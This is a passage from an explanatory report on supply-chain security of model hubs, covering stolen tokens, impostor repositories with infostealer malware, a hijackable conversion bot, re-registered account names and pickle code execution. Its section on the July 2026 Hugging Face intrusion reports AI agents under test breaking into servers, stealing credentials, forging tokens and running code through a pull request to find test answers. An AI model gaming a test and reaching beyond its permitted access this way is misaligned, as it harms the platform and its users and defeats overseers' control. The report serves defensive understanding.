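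They also compared signing rates before and after events that might have persuaded people to sign. Attackers broke into Docker Hub in April 2019, and more than 100,000 users had to secure their accounts, but signing there hardly changed. The SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software, had no visible effect on signing in any of the registries. Signing rates did change when a registry changed its policy. Publishers who had signed a package once were also far more likely than average to sign it again, about 40 times more likely on the registries where signing was optional.

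This evidence comes from comparing registries, not from an experiment, and it relies on the assumption that publishers on all four behave similarly. But the gap between 97% and 1% is so large that compulsory signing is the most likely explanation. The figures are also nearly three years old and count only signed commits, so they don't show how many publishers have since adopted the OpenSSF standard.

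### Tampering by an employee

Jiang and colleagues warn of rogue employees but give no example of one altering a model. The threat is still hard to dismiss because some employees need access to the storage to do their jobs.

An employee who tampers with files can evade detection more easily than an intruder. She has a good reason to log in, so her visits look ordinary in the logs. She probably knows which actions the operator monitors, and she may be able to edit the logs. The operator can make tampering harder by requiring a second employee to approve any direct change to stored files, and can protect its logs by sending them to a system that the storage team can't alter. Downloaders can't see whether a hub does either.

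Commercial hubs need an extra precaution when the publisher and the hub operator are the same company, as on NVIDIA NGC. Hugging Face's staff cannot access the university group's private key, but Nvidia's signature on a model would protect users from a rogue storage engineer only if that engineer could neither use Nvidia's signing key nor persuade a colleague to sign an altered file.

### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

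In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and took control of some of its servers. They were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the intrusion began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers automatically process datasets that users upload, and this one exploited two flaws in that process to run the intruders' code on one of the machines. The intruders then gained control of the whole machine and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and clusters (groups of machines that run programs together). Over a weekend, they used these credentials to move into several internal clusters.

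An ordinary user's permission to publish a dataset was enough for the intruders to reach machines that only staff should control.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the incident in August. Its investigators found that the agents had run code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and had gone from a single program to administrator-level control in several clusters in under 13 hours. noze's summary of Hugging Face's findings, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, mentions one shared credential with full administrator rights. An intruder who steals such a credential can use it on every system that accepts it.

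Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site), and that it had verified its published packages and container images as clean. The second finding is stronger, because verifying a package means comparing it with something known to be good, whereas finding no evidence of tampering may only mean that nothing suspicious turned up in the logs. Hugging Face did not explain in the disclosure how it had checked the models. With so few signed commits, it could not have relied on publishers' signatures for most of them.

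Hugging Face was still investigating at that point. On 27 July it published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). As quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company concluded that the intruders had accessed no customer content except five datasets, and that the attack had affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages.

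Whether the intruders could have changed models or packages is a separate matter. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes the same distinction: the fact that no unauthorised package went out does not show that nobody had the access to send one. OpenAI's report contains several findings that bear on this:

- The agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts had write access. They could therefore have changed repositories belonging to those users, as any thief with the same credentials could.
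- They forged an access token with signing material taken from Hugging Face's servers, and used it to download a private file from a user's account. A hub that accepts a forged token for reading might also accept one for writing, but OpenAI describes only the download.
- They changed one of Hugging Face's private source-code repositories and opened a draft pull request, which made the company's automatic testing system run their code. The pull request was closed, and the change never became part of a release or reached the live site.

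The agents could therefore write to some repositories, and they used that access to change source code. Software companies normally build packages from source repositories, so the agents had at least part of a route to published packages, but the report does not show that this particular change could have reached users. The published evidence that they could have altered the weights of other people's public models is indirect. Administrator rights in a cluster may or may not include permission to overwrite the storage where the models are kept, and neither company has reported an attempt to do so.

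The outcome also depended on what the intruders wanted, since an attacker trying to replace weights would have acted differently that weekend. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the technical account, said that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out.

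Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and advised users to replace their own access tokens. Users can also check their models without relying on the company's investigation. Anyone who recorded a model's hash before July can download the same revision again and compare the hashes. Users who first downloaded a model during the intrusion would need to get a hash or signature directly from the publisher.

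## Hijacked accounts and impostors at open hubs

An attacker can reach a hub's users without breaking into its servers. At an open hub, she can steal the account of someone who maintains a popular model, publish a model that people mistake for a popular one, or propose a change to somebody else's model. An attacker who proposes a change has to convince only one maintainer, rather than each user separately as an impostor must.

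### What a stolen account can change

People often publish models using a program that identifies itself to Hugging Face with an access token, a string of characters that works in place of a password. Anyone who copies the token can act as its owner. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* lists three kinds. A read token lets its holder download whatever the owner can download, including private models. A write token adds permission to change whatever the owner can change. A fine-grained token works only for the repositories and actions that the owner selects.

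If the owner belongs to an organisation, the token can't do more there than the owner's role allows. Hugging Face now has four roles:

| Owner's role | With a stolen read token, a thief can | With a stolen write token, a thief can also |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Download the organisation's models, including private ones | Do nothing more |
| Contributor | Download the same models | Publish new models under the organisation's name and change those the owner created |
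| Write | Download the same models | Change, rename or delete any of the organisation's models |
| Admin | Download the same models | Change, rename or delete any of the organisation's models |

The last two rows are the same because a write token only adds permissions over repositories. A thief with an admin's password could also manage the organisation's members. He might add an account of his own, which would keep its access after the admin replaced every token.

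An ordinary write token covers every organisation its owner belongs to. Suppose a researcher in the university group that trained the bird-call network once helped a drone company with a model and never left the company's organisation on Hugging Face. If someone steals the token she uses for the bird network, they may also be able to change the drone company's models. On paid plans, the company can reduce this risk by giving her the "no_access" role, which limits her to the groups of repositories that an administrator adds her to.

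### How many models one account can reach

In 2022, Jiang and colleagues used the commit histories of all the models on Hugging Face to count how many repositories each maintainer had worked on. A small number of maintainers had access to a disproportionate share of the repositories. Jiang and colleagues write that an attacker who took over one of these maintainers' accounts could influence hundreds of models.

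Some individuals have published even more. For their 2023 study of model reuse, Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, who had each contributed between 4 and 2,500 models. The highest figure equals about 4% of the repositories in the study's snapshot of the site. These users were not typical, because the researchers had sought out the most prolific contributors.

It is less clear how models compare with ordinary software in this respect. Jiang and colleagues write in the 2022 paper that their results resemble earlier ones for npm, but suggest that models may be spread more evenly among maintainers than npm packages because a model costs more to develop. If so, a stolen account would usually do less damage on a model hub than on npm.

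Commit histories are also an imperfect record of who can change what. A member with the write role who has only corrected one model card would count as having one repository, although she can change everything the organisation owns. The count can also be too high, because it includes people who have since lost access. The number of repositories doesn't fully measure the risk either, since an account with one widely used model may be worth more to an attacker than an account with a thousand models that nobody downloads.

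### Tokens in public code

A thief can find tokens by searching public code, because programmers sometimes paste a token into a script and publish the script without removing it. Lanyado (2023), in *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, describes how his company, Lasso Security, searched GitHub and Hugging Face for strings that looked like tokens. GitHub showed only the first 100 results of each search, so the researchers ran a separate, narrower search for every combination of the first two letters. They then sent each string to Hugging Face's whoami service, which reports whether a token is valid, who owns it and what it can do.

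The researchers found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave them access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these tokens, 655 had write permission, 77 of them for organisations' repositories. Lanyado writes that the company had full write access to the organisations behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience Workshop's Bloom and EleutherAI's Pythia, three well-known families of language models. To demonstrate this, the researchers created a repository called "test" under Meta's name.

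A contributor can create a repository without being able to change existing models, so creating one is weaker proof of access than changing a model. But the researchers had also used whoami to see what permissions each owner had in each organisation. They did not report altering any existing models, and the study doesn't show whether anyone else had found the tokens first. Many owners, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, revoked their tokens the same day Lasso warned them.

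Hugging Face has since introduced several ways to limit the damage from a leak:

- By June 2024 it had introduced fine-grained tokens. In its announcement, Hugging Face advised people working with an outside organisation not to use an ordinary write token, because it covers everything its owner can access.
- Administrators of organisations on paid plans can refuse ordinary read and write tokens and accept only fine-grained ones, according to Hugging Face. They can also look for members' tokens that are too broad or that nobody has replaced for a long time.
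- Since June 2026, an automated build system on a service such as GitHub can publish a model without a stored token, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). The system proves its identity at the start of each run and receives a token that soon expires, so programmers have no permanent token to leave in a script.
- The same month, Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) announced service accounts for organisations on its Enterprise plan. These belong to the organisation instead of a person, and they use only fine-grained tokens.

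Lanyado also urged Hugging Face to search for exposed tokens and revoke them. Anyone who finds a token can now submit it to Hugging Face, which cancels it immediately and emails the owner. Hugging Face gives the same reply whether or not the token was real, so a thief can't use the service to test stolen tokens. A researcher who repeated Lasso's search today could cancel the tokens in batches before contacting anyone.

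These measures help only if people use them. By default, organisations still accept ordinary write tokens. Hugging Face's *Fine-Grained Token Presets* (2026) announces ready-made sets of permissions, including one called "Full Access". An attacker with even a narrow token can do serious harm if the one model it covers is the organisation's most popular. When an administrator revokes an employee's token for one organisation, the token still works everywhere else.

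Credentials also continue to leak, including those that AI agents found in a public dataset during the July 2026 intrusion. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, examined 972,546 applications on Hugging Face and two similar platforms. Their software flagged 936 that seemed to reveal credentials in logs anyone could read, even though the developers had followed the official advice on storing them. They checked a sample by hand and confirmed many of the leaks. Hugging Face hides its own tokens in these logs, so on that platform the leaks mainly threaten accounts with other services.

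### How a malicious update spreads

Suppose the property developer who wants the bird network to miss owls buys a write token that a member of the university group left in a script. He uses it to upload altered weights to the group's repository, where the change looks like a colleague's work.

A user's program specifies the network but no revision. The next time the program loads the network, the client library finds that the cached copy is out of date and downloads the property developer's weights. The user hasn't changed any code, and reviewing the program would not reveal the problem.

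The altered weights reach different machines at different times. A server that loaded the network last month keeps the old weights in memory until someone restarts it, while a new server with an empty cache downloads the altered ones immediately. A company with several servers could therefore run both versions at once, and whether it finds the owls in a recording could depend on which server processes it.

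Revision pinning prevents the automatic download, because the property developer's commit leaves earlier revisions unchanged. The pin has to use a commit's identifier rather than a branch or tag name, because anyone with write access can move those names to another commit.

A user who pins a revision also won't receive genuine corrections automatically. This matters less for large models than for ordinary software, because publishers rarely retrain large models. One engineer told Jiang and colleagues about a large language model that nobody had retrained, despite problems during its original training, because it was too large.

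Waiting a few weeks before moving to a new revision can help, since the group that publishes the model may notice a commit that none of its members made. Someone who has hijacked an account may also be able to delete the whole repository, so keeping a copy protects users who depend on a particular revision.

### The fake Privacy Filter

An attacker who can't get into a trusted account can imitate one. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). By 7 May, a malicious imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter was first on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories.

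The fullest account is HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). HiddenLayer sells security for AI systems, and its researchers identified the malware. They describe the repository as typosquatting, although users could reach it without mistyping anything. "Privacy-filter" was the name of OpenAI's product, and "Open-OSS" could pass for a project that shares open-source software.

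The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

The file loader.py first printed fake training results to look like an ordinary program for loading a model. A function whose name suggested that it checked the files for errors then fetched a command from a public text-sharing website and ran it in a hidden window. On Linux and macOS, the command failed silently. On Windows, it led to the download of an infostealer, which collected passwords and cookies saved in web browsers, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots, and sent them to the attacker.

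Pinning a revision would not have made loader.py safe. The harmful command was on a different website, so the attacker could replace it without changing the repository. A user who had read every file in the pinned revision still could not know what the program would download later.

An infostealer can also give its operator access to more hub accounts. It can steal the browser cookies that keep a person logged in, and HiddenLayer warns that a thief can use these to bypass multi-factor authentication (a check in addition to the password). If a victim maintained models on Hugging Face, the attacker might be able to use her account to replace them. HiddenLayer does not report that this happened.

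### Manufactured popularity

The fake Privacy Filter reached about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes someone almost certainly inflated these figures to make the repository look legitimate.

The evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts, 504 had names made from a first name, a last name and three digits, and another 153 used an adjective, a noun and four digits. Real people choose names like these, but it is very unlikely that 98% of a genuine audience would.

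HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown for the downloads, which averaged nearly four a second. A program could easily produce that rate by requesting the files repeatedly, so the total is a poor guide to how many people the attacker infected. Even among the real downloaders, some would not have run the files, and others would have run them on Macs or Linux machines, where the malware did not work.

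False popularity works because engineers use popularity to choose models. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 users, and almost all said popularity was important. Most used it when selecting a model because they took it as a sign that other people trusted the model. One said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good place to start. A trending list makes the problem worse by showing the repository to people who were not looking for it, and some of them may add real downloads to the count.

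The same attacker may have tried this before. HiddenLayer found six repositories under the account anthfu, all uploaded on 24 April, with a nearly identical loader.py that fetched its command from the same address. Their names included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and several variants of Qwen. Some of the accounts that had liked the fake Privacy Filter also followed anthfu.

### Verified badges and takedowns

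A user could have avoided the fake by checking who published it. Hugging Face makes this easier by offering organisations a verified badge. According to Jiang and colleagues, an organisation submits its website address, and a Hugging Face employee confirms that the organisation controls the site. This stops an impostor who has copied a model card from getting a badge for OpenAI's website.

The badge helps most with a large company that people expect to have one. So few organisations had one in 2022 that users could infer very little from its absence on the account of a university group or a small firm. Organisations without a badge could link to a website and a GitHub account to look more credible, but an impostor can link to the same website. Even an account with the correct name may belong to an impostor, since Gu and colleagues found that Hugging Face lets people reuse the names of deleted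 accounts.

Jiang and colleagues also point out that an impostor need not copy an existing model. New neural network designs appear often, and users soon want versions trained on particular datasets. An attacker could look for a combination of design and dataset that nobody has published yet and offer it while posing as a legitimate organisation. Users would have no original to compare it with.

The badge can make a stolen account more dangerous. It confirms who controls the organisation's website, but not who uploaded the latest commit. If a thief uses a member's token to publish altered weights, those weights appear beside the same badge as the real ones.

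A hub can take down a malicious repository once someone recognises it. HiddenLayer described the fake Privacy Filter as still trending in the first version of its report, dated 7 May, and by the morning of 8 May had updated the report to say that Hugging Face had removed it. The response was quick, but the repository had already reached first place, and an outside company had to report it.

A takedown stops new downloads but doesn't help people who have already run the malware. HiddenLayer advised them to disconnect the computer and erase it completely, then use a different machine to replace every password and token stored on it. It also advised moving any cryptocurrency to a new wallet. An attacker whose malware still works can open another account and upload it again under a new name.

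### Pull requests from a trusted bot

People without write access can propose new weights in a pull request, but most maintainers would be wary of accepting them from a stranger. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (February 2024) describes how an attacker could have sent such a pull request from an account that maintainers already trusted.

The account, SFconvertbot, belonged to Hugging Face. Many models on the hub were in a PyTorch format that can run code when someone loads the file. Hugging Face had developed a safer format, Safetensors, and offered a service that converted models to it. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, even somebody else's. The service loaded the PyTorch file and saved its weights in the new format. SFconvertbot then submitted the result to the repository's maintainers as a pull request.

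HiddenLayer's researchers realised that the service could be attacked with the files it was meant to make safe. The service had to load a PyTorch file to convert it, and loading the file would run any code in it.

The researchers first tried a harmless command on their own copy of the service. The added code made the original file differ in size from the converted one by more than 1%, so a size check stopped the conversion. They then wrote code that replaced the check with a function that did nothing useful. With this version, Hugging Face's live service converted their model and opened a pull request.

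According to the program's source code, any code running in the same environment could access the bot's token. The researchers showed that such code could contact an outside server, but they stopped before taking the token. Their evidence strongly suggests that an attacker could have stolen it and used it to send pull requests as SFconvertbot to any repository on the site.

They also suspected that an attacker could alter the service so that it tampered with every model it converted afterwards. They tested this only on an imitation of the service they had built. Their changes persisted after they reloaded the page, which makes the attack plausible but does not prove that it would have worked on the real service.

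Maintainers had good reasons to trust the bot, which offered a security improvement on behalf of the hub and had made 42,657 contributions by the time of the study. On one of Google's image models, the maintainers had accepted only the bot's pull request and had rejected another that would have changed the model's description. That model had more than 3.8 million downloads in a month. HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with the model.

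Hugging Face could have kept the bot's token away from the part of the service that loaded strangers' files. Maintainers could only protect themselves by checking what the bot sent. A verified badge or a narrower token would not have solved the problem, because the pull requests would really have come from Hugging Face's account and the bot needed permission to open them.

A conversion should not change the weights, so a maintainer can use a short program to compare every number in the two files, preferably on an isolated machine in case the PyTorch file contains harmful code. If any number differs, she can reject the pull request. File size is not a useful check, because weights with a backdoor can take up exactly as much space as the originals.

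This method doesn't work for a pull request that claims to improve a model, since the numbers are supposed to change. If the maintainer doesn't know the sender, she can ask for the training data and script, inspect them and train the new version herself. That may take an afternoon for a small bird-call network, but for a large language model it could cost more than the improvement is worth.

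## What review and staff-only publishing prevent

A maintainer who lacks the resources to check a stranger's weights can reject them. Staff at a gated hub can likewise reject whole models, and a commercial hub accepts nothing from outside. These restrictions protect users well against some attackers and hardly at all against others, but researchers have measured very little of this difference.

### The argument for fewer writers

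Jiang and colleagues argue in their 2022 survey that changes to models on gated and commercial hubs are less likely to be malicious, because fewer people can make them and the hub has some reason to trust those people. The drawback is that fewer contributors produce fewer models and fewer new ideas.

The argument is convincing for attacks that depend on anyone being able to publish. Whoever uploaded the fake Privacy Filter to Hugging Face needed only an account. At a gated hub, they would have needed staff to approve a copy of OpenAI's model card that told users to run an unexplained program. At a commercial hub, they could not have submitted it. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also began with an ordinary user's upload, which a hub closed to outsiders would not have accepted.

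Review can greatly reduce the number of new models a hub receives. Siddiq and colleagues counted the repositories added to five platforms between October 2022 and September 2025. Neither PyTorch Hub nor OpenMMLab, a collection of computer-vision models whose maintainers review every contribution, gained any. Hugging Face gained 4,898 in April 2025 alone, counting only models that come with their own code. Review is probably not the whole explanation, since developers may have preferred the site with the most users.

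A large hub would also struggle to review every model. Hugging Face has added an average of about 2,000 models a day since the 2022 survey. If each review took half an hour, the company would need about 125 people reviewing models full time, every day of the year. The gated hubs in the survey could review their models partly because they had so few.

The main weakness of the argument is that Jiang and colleagues reasoned from the hubs' admission rules. They did not see the restricted hubs' defences, studied only one open hub, and did not count attacks at any type of hub. Their conclusion that restricted access reduces the risk is plausible, but the survey does not show by how much.

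### Changes after approval

Staff can review only the files an author has submitted. If the author can later change those files without approval, users may download files that staff never reviewed. TensorFlow Hub addressed this in 2022 by approving updates as well as new models, but PyTorch Hub did not.

Jiang and colleagues call PyTorch Hub gated, while Siddiq and colleagues write that it trusts all uploads and verifies none automatically. The descriptions fit different parts of the service, because staff review the official list but the client library also loads unlisted repositories. Even a listed model's files stay in its author's repository. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, the hub performs no automated security scans or integrity checks on them.

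PyTorch's current documentation requires a published model to be in a branch or tag and says it "can't be a random commit". A branch or tag can later be changed to point to different files, and PyTorch staff don't have to see those files first.

The weights don't have to be in the repository either. In one of the documentation's examples, the loading code downloads a checkpoint from PyTorch's server, but an author could use the address of a different server. If the author later replaced the file at that address, the repository would look the same as it did when staff approved it.

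The file name in that example ends in eight characters, which PyTorch's source code treats as part of a hash. Comparing them with the file's hash would catch a damaged download, but eight characters, like a shortened commit identifier, are too few to stop an attacker from finding another file that matches. An author who controls the loading code could also change the file name.

PyTorch's trust_repo setting gives users a chance to stop before loading an unfamiliar repository. For the function that lists a repository's models, the current default is "check", which prompts the user to confirm unless the repository is already trusted. In an older version of PyTorch's documentation, the setting was empty by default.

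A 2025 copy of PyTorch's source code lists four trusted owners: facebookresearch, facebookincubator, pytorch and fairinternal. These are GitHub accounts, so the list does not show which models staff have reviewed. If a university group's bird-call network had passed review, the group would still not be on the list, and its users would get the same question about trust as someone loading a stranger's model.

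Review also works better for code than for weights. A reviewer can read a short loading program and notice that it contacts an unknown server, but she can't find a backdoor by reading millions of numbers. Accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor in the property developer's altered bird network unless a test recording happened to contain both an owl and the faint tone that hides it.

### Attackers who don't need approval

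A dishonest reviewer can approve her own altered model, or one that a friend submits. At a commercial hub, the person who prepares a model and the person who checks it may work on the same team. Restricting write access reduces the number of people who can attack, but it doesn't stop those who still have access, and users may be less suspicious of them. A hub can reduce this risk by requiring a second reviewer from another team, although this does little to help find backdoors if neither reviewer can read the weights.

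Someone who steals a staff member's account gets that person's permissions. If the hub requires approval for each update, the thief must also deceive a reviewer or steal a reviewer's account.

A software flaw can let an attacker bypass the admission process. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describes one from February 2026 in Vertex AI Experiments, a tool on Google's platform for building and running models. The tool kept files in cloud storage buckets whose names an outsider could predict. By creating a bucket with the predicted name first, an attacker without an account could run code in other customers' environments, steal their models or tamper with them. Google told customers they did not need to do anything to be protected. Restricting who may publish would not have prevented the attack, because the attacker did not need to publish a model.

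### Safeguards on five platforms

Siddiq and colleagues compared what the five platforms in their study do about models that come with their own code. They read each platform's documentation and, where they could, its source code. The results describe the platforms as of October 2025:

| Platform | How models get in | Automated scanning | Warnings about a model's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Any user can upload | Every upload, for malware, dangerous files and leaked credentials | Banners on the site and a label on each scanned file |
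| ModelScope | Any user can upload | None documented | Only after download |
| OpenCSG | Any user can upload; moderation is optional | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Authors apply for the official list, but the library also loads unlisted repositories | None documented | A question before loading |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review each pull request | None documented | None documented |

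A platform marked "none documented" may still scan files without telling anyone. Hugging Face, which lets anyone publish, documents the most scans and warnings, while OpenMMLab documents none and relies on its review. This difference makes some sense, because Hugging Face can't examine each model by hand and has to rely on software, while OpenMMLab's maintainers may see no need to warn users about code they have already read. OpenCSG, however, documents no scans or warnings and doesn't require review.

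OpenMMLab's users therefore depend almost entirely on those maintainers. If a reviewer misses malicious code, OpenMMLab has no documented scan to catch it and gives users no warning. Hugging Face's scanners can miss malicious code too, because they mostly search for known patterns. None of the five platforms fully isolates a model's code from the rest of the user's computer, so malicious code that gets through can do serious damage on any of them.

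### What the weakness rates measure

Siddiq and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in the code itself. They collected 128,487 Python files and kept the 67,009 that could run when somebody loads a model. They then checked those files with several programs that search for insecure code without running it. The next table gives the share of repositories in which three of those programs found at least one problem:

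| Platform | Repositories with custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 7.70% | 4.60% | 5.16% |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 31.92% | 4.54% | 0.50% |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 6.73% | 15.94% | 5.04% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 46.15% | 38.46% | No findings |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 75.00% | 12.50% | No findings |

The figures are not evidence that review makes a hub more dangerous, even though OpenMMLab looks almost ten times as bad as Hugging Face in the Bandit column.

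Most of Bandit's warnings are about a very minor issue. On OpenMMLab, 848 of roughly 980 were about assert statements, which stop a program if something the programmer expects to be true is false. Bandit rates these warnings as low severity, but a single one is enough to put a repository in the 75%. Another 124 warnings were about passwords written into the code. Some of these may be false alarms, since a "token" is a login credential in most software but a piece of text in a language model. The most common high-severity warning on OpenMMLab appeared only four times.

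Bandit also produced more warnings for OpenMMLab's repositories, averaging about 60 each against fewer than three on Hugging Face, probably because OpenMMLab's repositories contain far more code. A long program is more likely than a short one to include at least one assert statement, regardless of who reviewed it.

The small number of repositories is also a problem. Siddiq and colleagues examined all 16 on OpenMMLab and all 26 on PyTorch Hub, so the rates are accurate for those platforms. But if the maintainers of one OpenMMLab repository cleaned up their code, the platform's rate would fall by six percentage points. Two small collections can't represent reviewed hubs in general, especially since PyTorch Hub counts as reviewed only under the 2022 classification.

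Platforms with the same admission rule also differ widely. OpenCSG and Hugging Face both accept uploads from anyone, yet Bandit flagged four times as large a share of repositories on OpenCSG. The ranking also depends on the program used, since ModelScope has the lowest rate of the five platforms under Bandit but the second highest under Semgrep. Something other than review must explain much of this variation.

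The percentages also leave out models without custom code, which make up more than 98% of the 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories in the study. Bandit flagged 2,824 repositories there, which is 7.70% of those with custom code but about 0.13% of the whole site. The 7.70% figure is more useful to someone who has already decided to run a model's code, and the 0.13% figure to someone choosing from the whole site. On PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, the two rates are the same because every repository has custom code.

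Above all, staff review is supposed to keep out people who want to cause harm, and careless code doesn't show that its author is one of them. The researchers also searched for known malicious patterns with another program, YARA, which flagged 12 of OpenMMLab's 16 repositories. However, the most common matches there were a generic "suspicious signature" and the signatures of audio file formats. The study gives no reliable rate of malicious models on any of the five platforms, so it neither confirms nor refutes Jiang and colleagues' argument.

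Semgrep found problems in 10 of PyTorch Hub's 26 repositories, mostly unsafe ways of loading files or running text as code, which are more serious than assert statements. The hub had added nothing since at least October 2022, so the code is old and may reflect the habits of the time. Even so, being on the official list does not mean that a repository's code follows good security practice.

### Catalogues that import from open hubs

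In 2022, the staff of commercial hubs often adapted existing models before publishing them. Cloud companies now also offer models from Hugging Face in their own catalogues, and customers can start running them on the company's machines in a few steps. Microsoft has announced an arrangement that gives its customers more than ten thousand of these models. Microsoft's staff decide which models to include, but the people who published them on Hugging Face needed nobody's approval.

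The checks on those files may also come from the open hub. According to Google Cloud's documentation, Google's catalogue, Model Garden, relies on scans by Hugging Face and its security partners for models from that site, and blocks any that they find unsafe. Customers can still run models that the scans rate only as suspicious, though the catalogue marks them, according to a 2025 version of the page. A malicious file that gets past Hugging Face's scanners could therefore also reach Google's customers, on a page that carries Google's name.

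### Re-registered account names

A catalogue can also import the wrong person's model. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) showed how this could happen at Google and Microsoft. Saraf and Balassiano work for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of the account name and the model name, separated by a slash. If the owner deletes the account, anyone can register the account name again. The new owner can then create a model with the same full name as the old one. A program that requests the model by name cannot detect that the owner has changed.

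Suppose the university group deletes its account after the bird-call project ends. Programs that download the network stop working, so their users at least know something is wrong. The property developer then registers the group's old name and uploads his altered network. The programs start working again, and their users may assume Hugging Face has fixed a fault.

Users get no such warning if the group first transfers the network to another account. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, even after the group deletes its old account. When the property developer registers the old name and creates a model there, the redirection stops and the same request fetches his network instead.

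Saraf and Balassiano searched the catalogues of Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Google's Vertex AI, which includes Model Garden, for models whose owners had deleted their accounts. They found several in each. On Vertex AI, these models still had a green check mark, which meant Google had verified that the model could run on its platform. The mark did not show that the original owner still controlled the name.

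The researchers registered one abandoned name from each catalogue and uploaded a model containing a reverse shell. Running the models through the two platforms gave them control of the environments that hosted the models. Google's was a separate container with limited access to other resources. On Microsoft's platform, they obtained the permissions of the service running the model, which they describe as a first foothold in a customer's cloud account. They removed the harmful code after each demonstration.

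The demonstrations show that the attack worked, but Saraf and Balassiano don't report any criminals using it. They found thousands of open-source projects on GitHub that referred to models by names that anyone could claim. Unit 42 found several more on Kaggle, the platform that took over TensorFlow Hub's models.

### What Google and Microsoft did

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models whose owners have disappeared, and customers can't deploy any that it finds.

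This should stop most attempts, since an attacker can't take a name until the owner has given it up. But if an attacker registered the name within hours, the next scan might find an account under that name as usual. Google could prevent this by recording which account originally published each model, or by keeping its own copy of the files. The researchers don't say whether it does either.

The researchers don't describe any fix by Microsoft. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that they also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but it mentions a countermeasure only from Google. Hugging Face still let people reuse the names of deleted accounts when Gu and colleagues studied it for their 2026 paper.

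Microsoft has since introduced a way of importing models that would prevent the attack in most cases. Hugging Face (2026) describes a collection of its models on Microsoft Foundry, which was in preview when the article was published in July. Microsoft downloads a model's weights from Hugging Face once and stores them on its own servers. If someone later takes over the original name, Microsoft's customers keep getting the stored copy. The article doesn't mention Unit 42's findings or explain what happened to models already in Microsoft's older catalogue.

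Microsoft also accepts only the Safetensors format for this collection. It inspects each repository for custom code and either fixes or excludes any model that would need to run third-party Python code while loading. The loader.py file in the fake Privacy Filter would have been very unlikely to pass.

Altered weights would have a better chance of passing review. The companies choose models partly based on what is trending on Hugging Face, and the fake Privacy Filter topped that list within days. Microsoft then checks the downloaded weights against the model card, but the publisher writes the card. If the property developer made his altered bird network popular enough and described its ordinary performance accurately, it could pass both steps. Microsoft would then store it and keep offering it to customers, even if Hugging Face later removed the original.

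People who download models can protect their programs without waiting for either company. Saraf and Balassiano advise them to pin a commit, so that if someone else registers the account name, the download will fail because the new account doesn't have that commit. Users can also keep their own copy of a model they have checked. To find names that someone else could claim, they need to search all their code, including default settings and example notebooks, which may refer to models the current developers don't know they are using.

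## Harm through files that run code

Microsoft's newer collection of Hugging Face models accepts only Safetensors files and excludes models that need third-party Python code. Both rules protect customers from models that run a program when loaded. Such a program normally has the same permissions as the person loading the model, so it can read their files, use any passwords and keys on the machine, and contact other computers. The model may still work perfectly after the program has run.

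Attackers use three kinds of file to get harmful code to run. Pickle files hold instructions for rebuilding saved objects, and an attacker can add their own instructions. Some repositories include Python files that the client library runs when it loads a model. Chat templates, which format a user's messages for a language model, usually can't run a program, but an attacker can use them to trick a person or an AI agent into running one.

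### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects. A network in memory consists of objects such as tables of numbers (tensors) and lists of layers. A pickle file contains short instructions for rebuilding those objects, and Python runs them in order as it reads the file.

Most of the danger comes from two instructions. GLOBAL fetches a Python function by name, and REDUCE calls a function with values from the file. In an unaltered copy of the university group's bird-call network, GLOBAL would fetch a function that builds a tensor, and REDUCE would call it with the tensor's size and the location of its numbers. An attacker can change the name so that GLOBAL fetches a function that runs operating-system commands. Python runs both versions the same way because each is an ordinary function call.

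Zhao and colleagues analyzed a real example from the repository MustEr/gpt2-elite. One instruction fetched a function that runs Python source code, and a later one passed that function a script that the attacker had placed in the file as text.

Many people use pickle without knowing it. PyTorch's usual model files (.pt, .pth or .bin) are typically ZIP archives with a pickle inside. In July 2024, these and other pickle files made up about 55% of the model files that Zhao and colleagues counted on Hugging Face.

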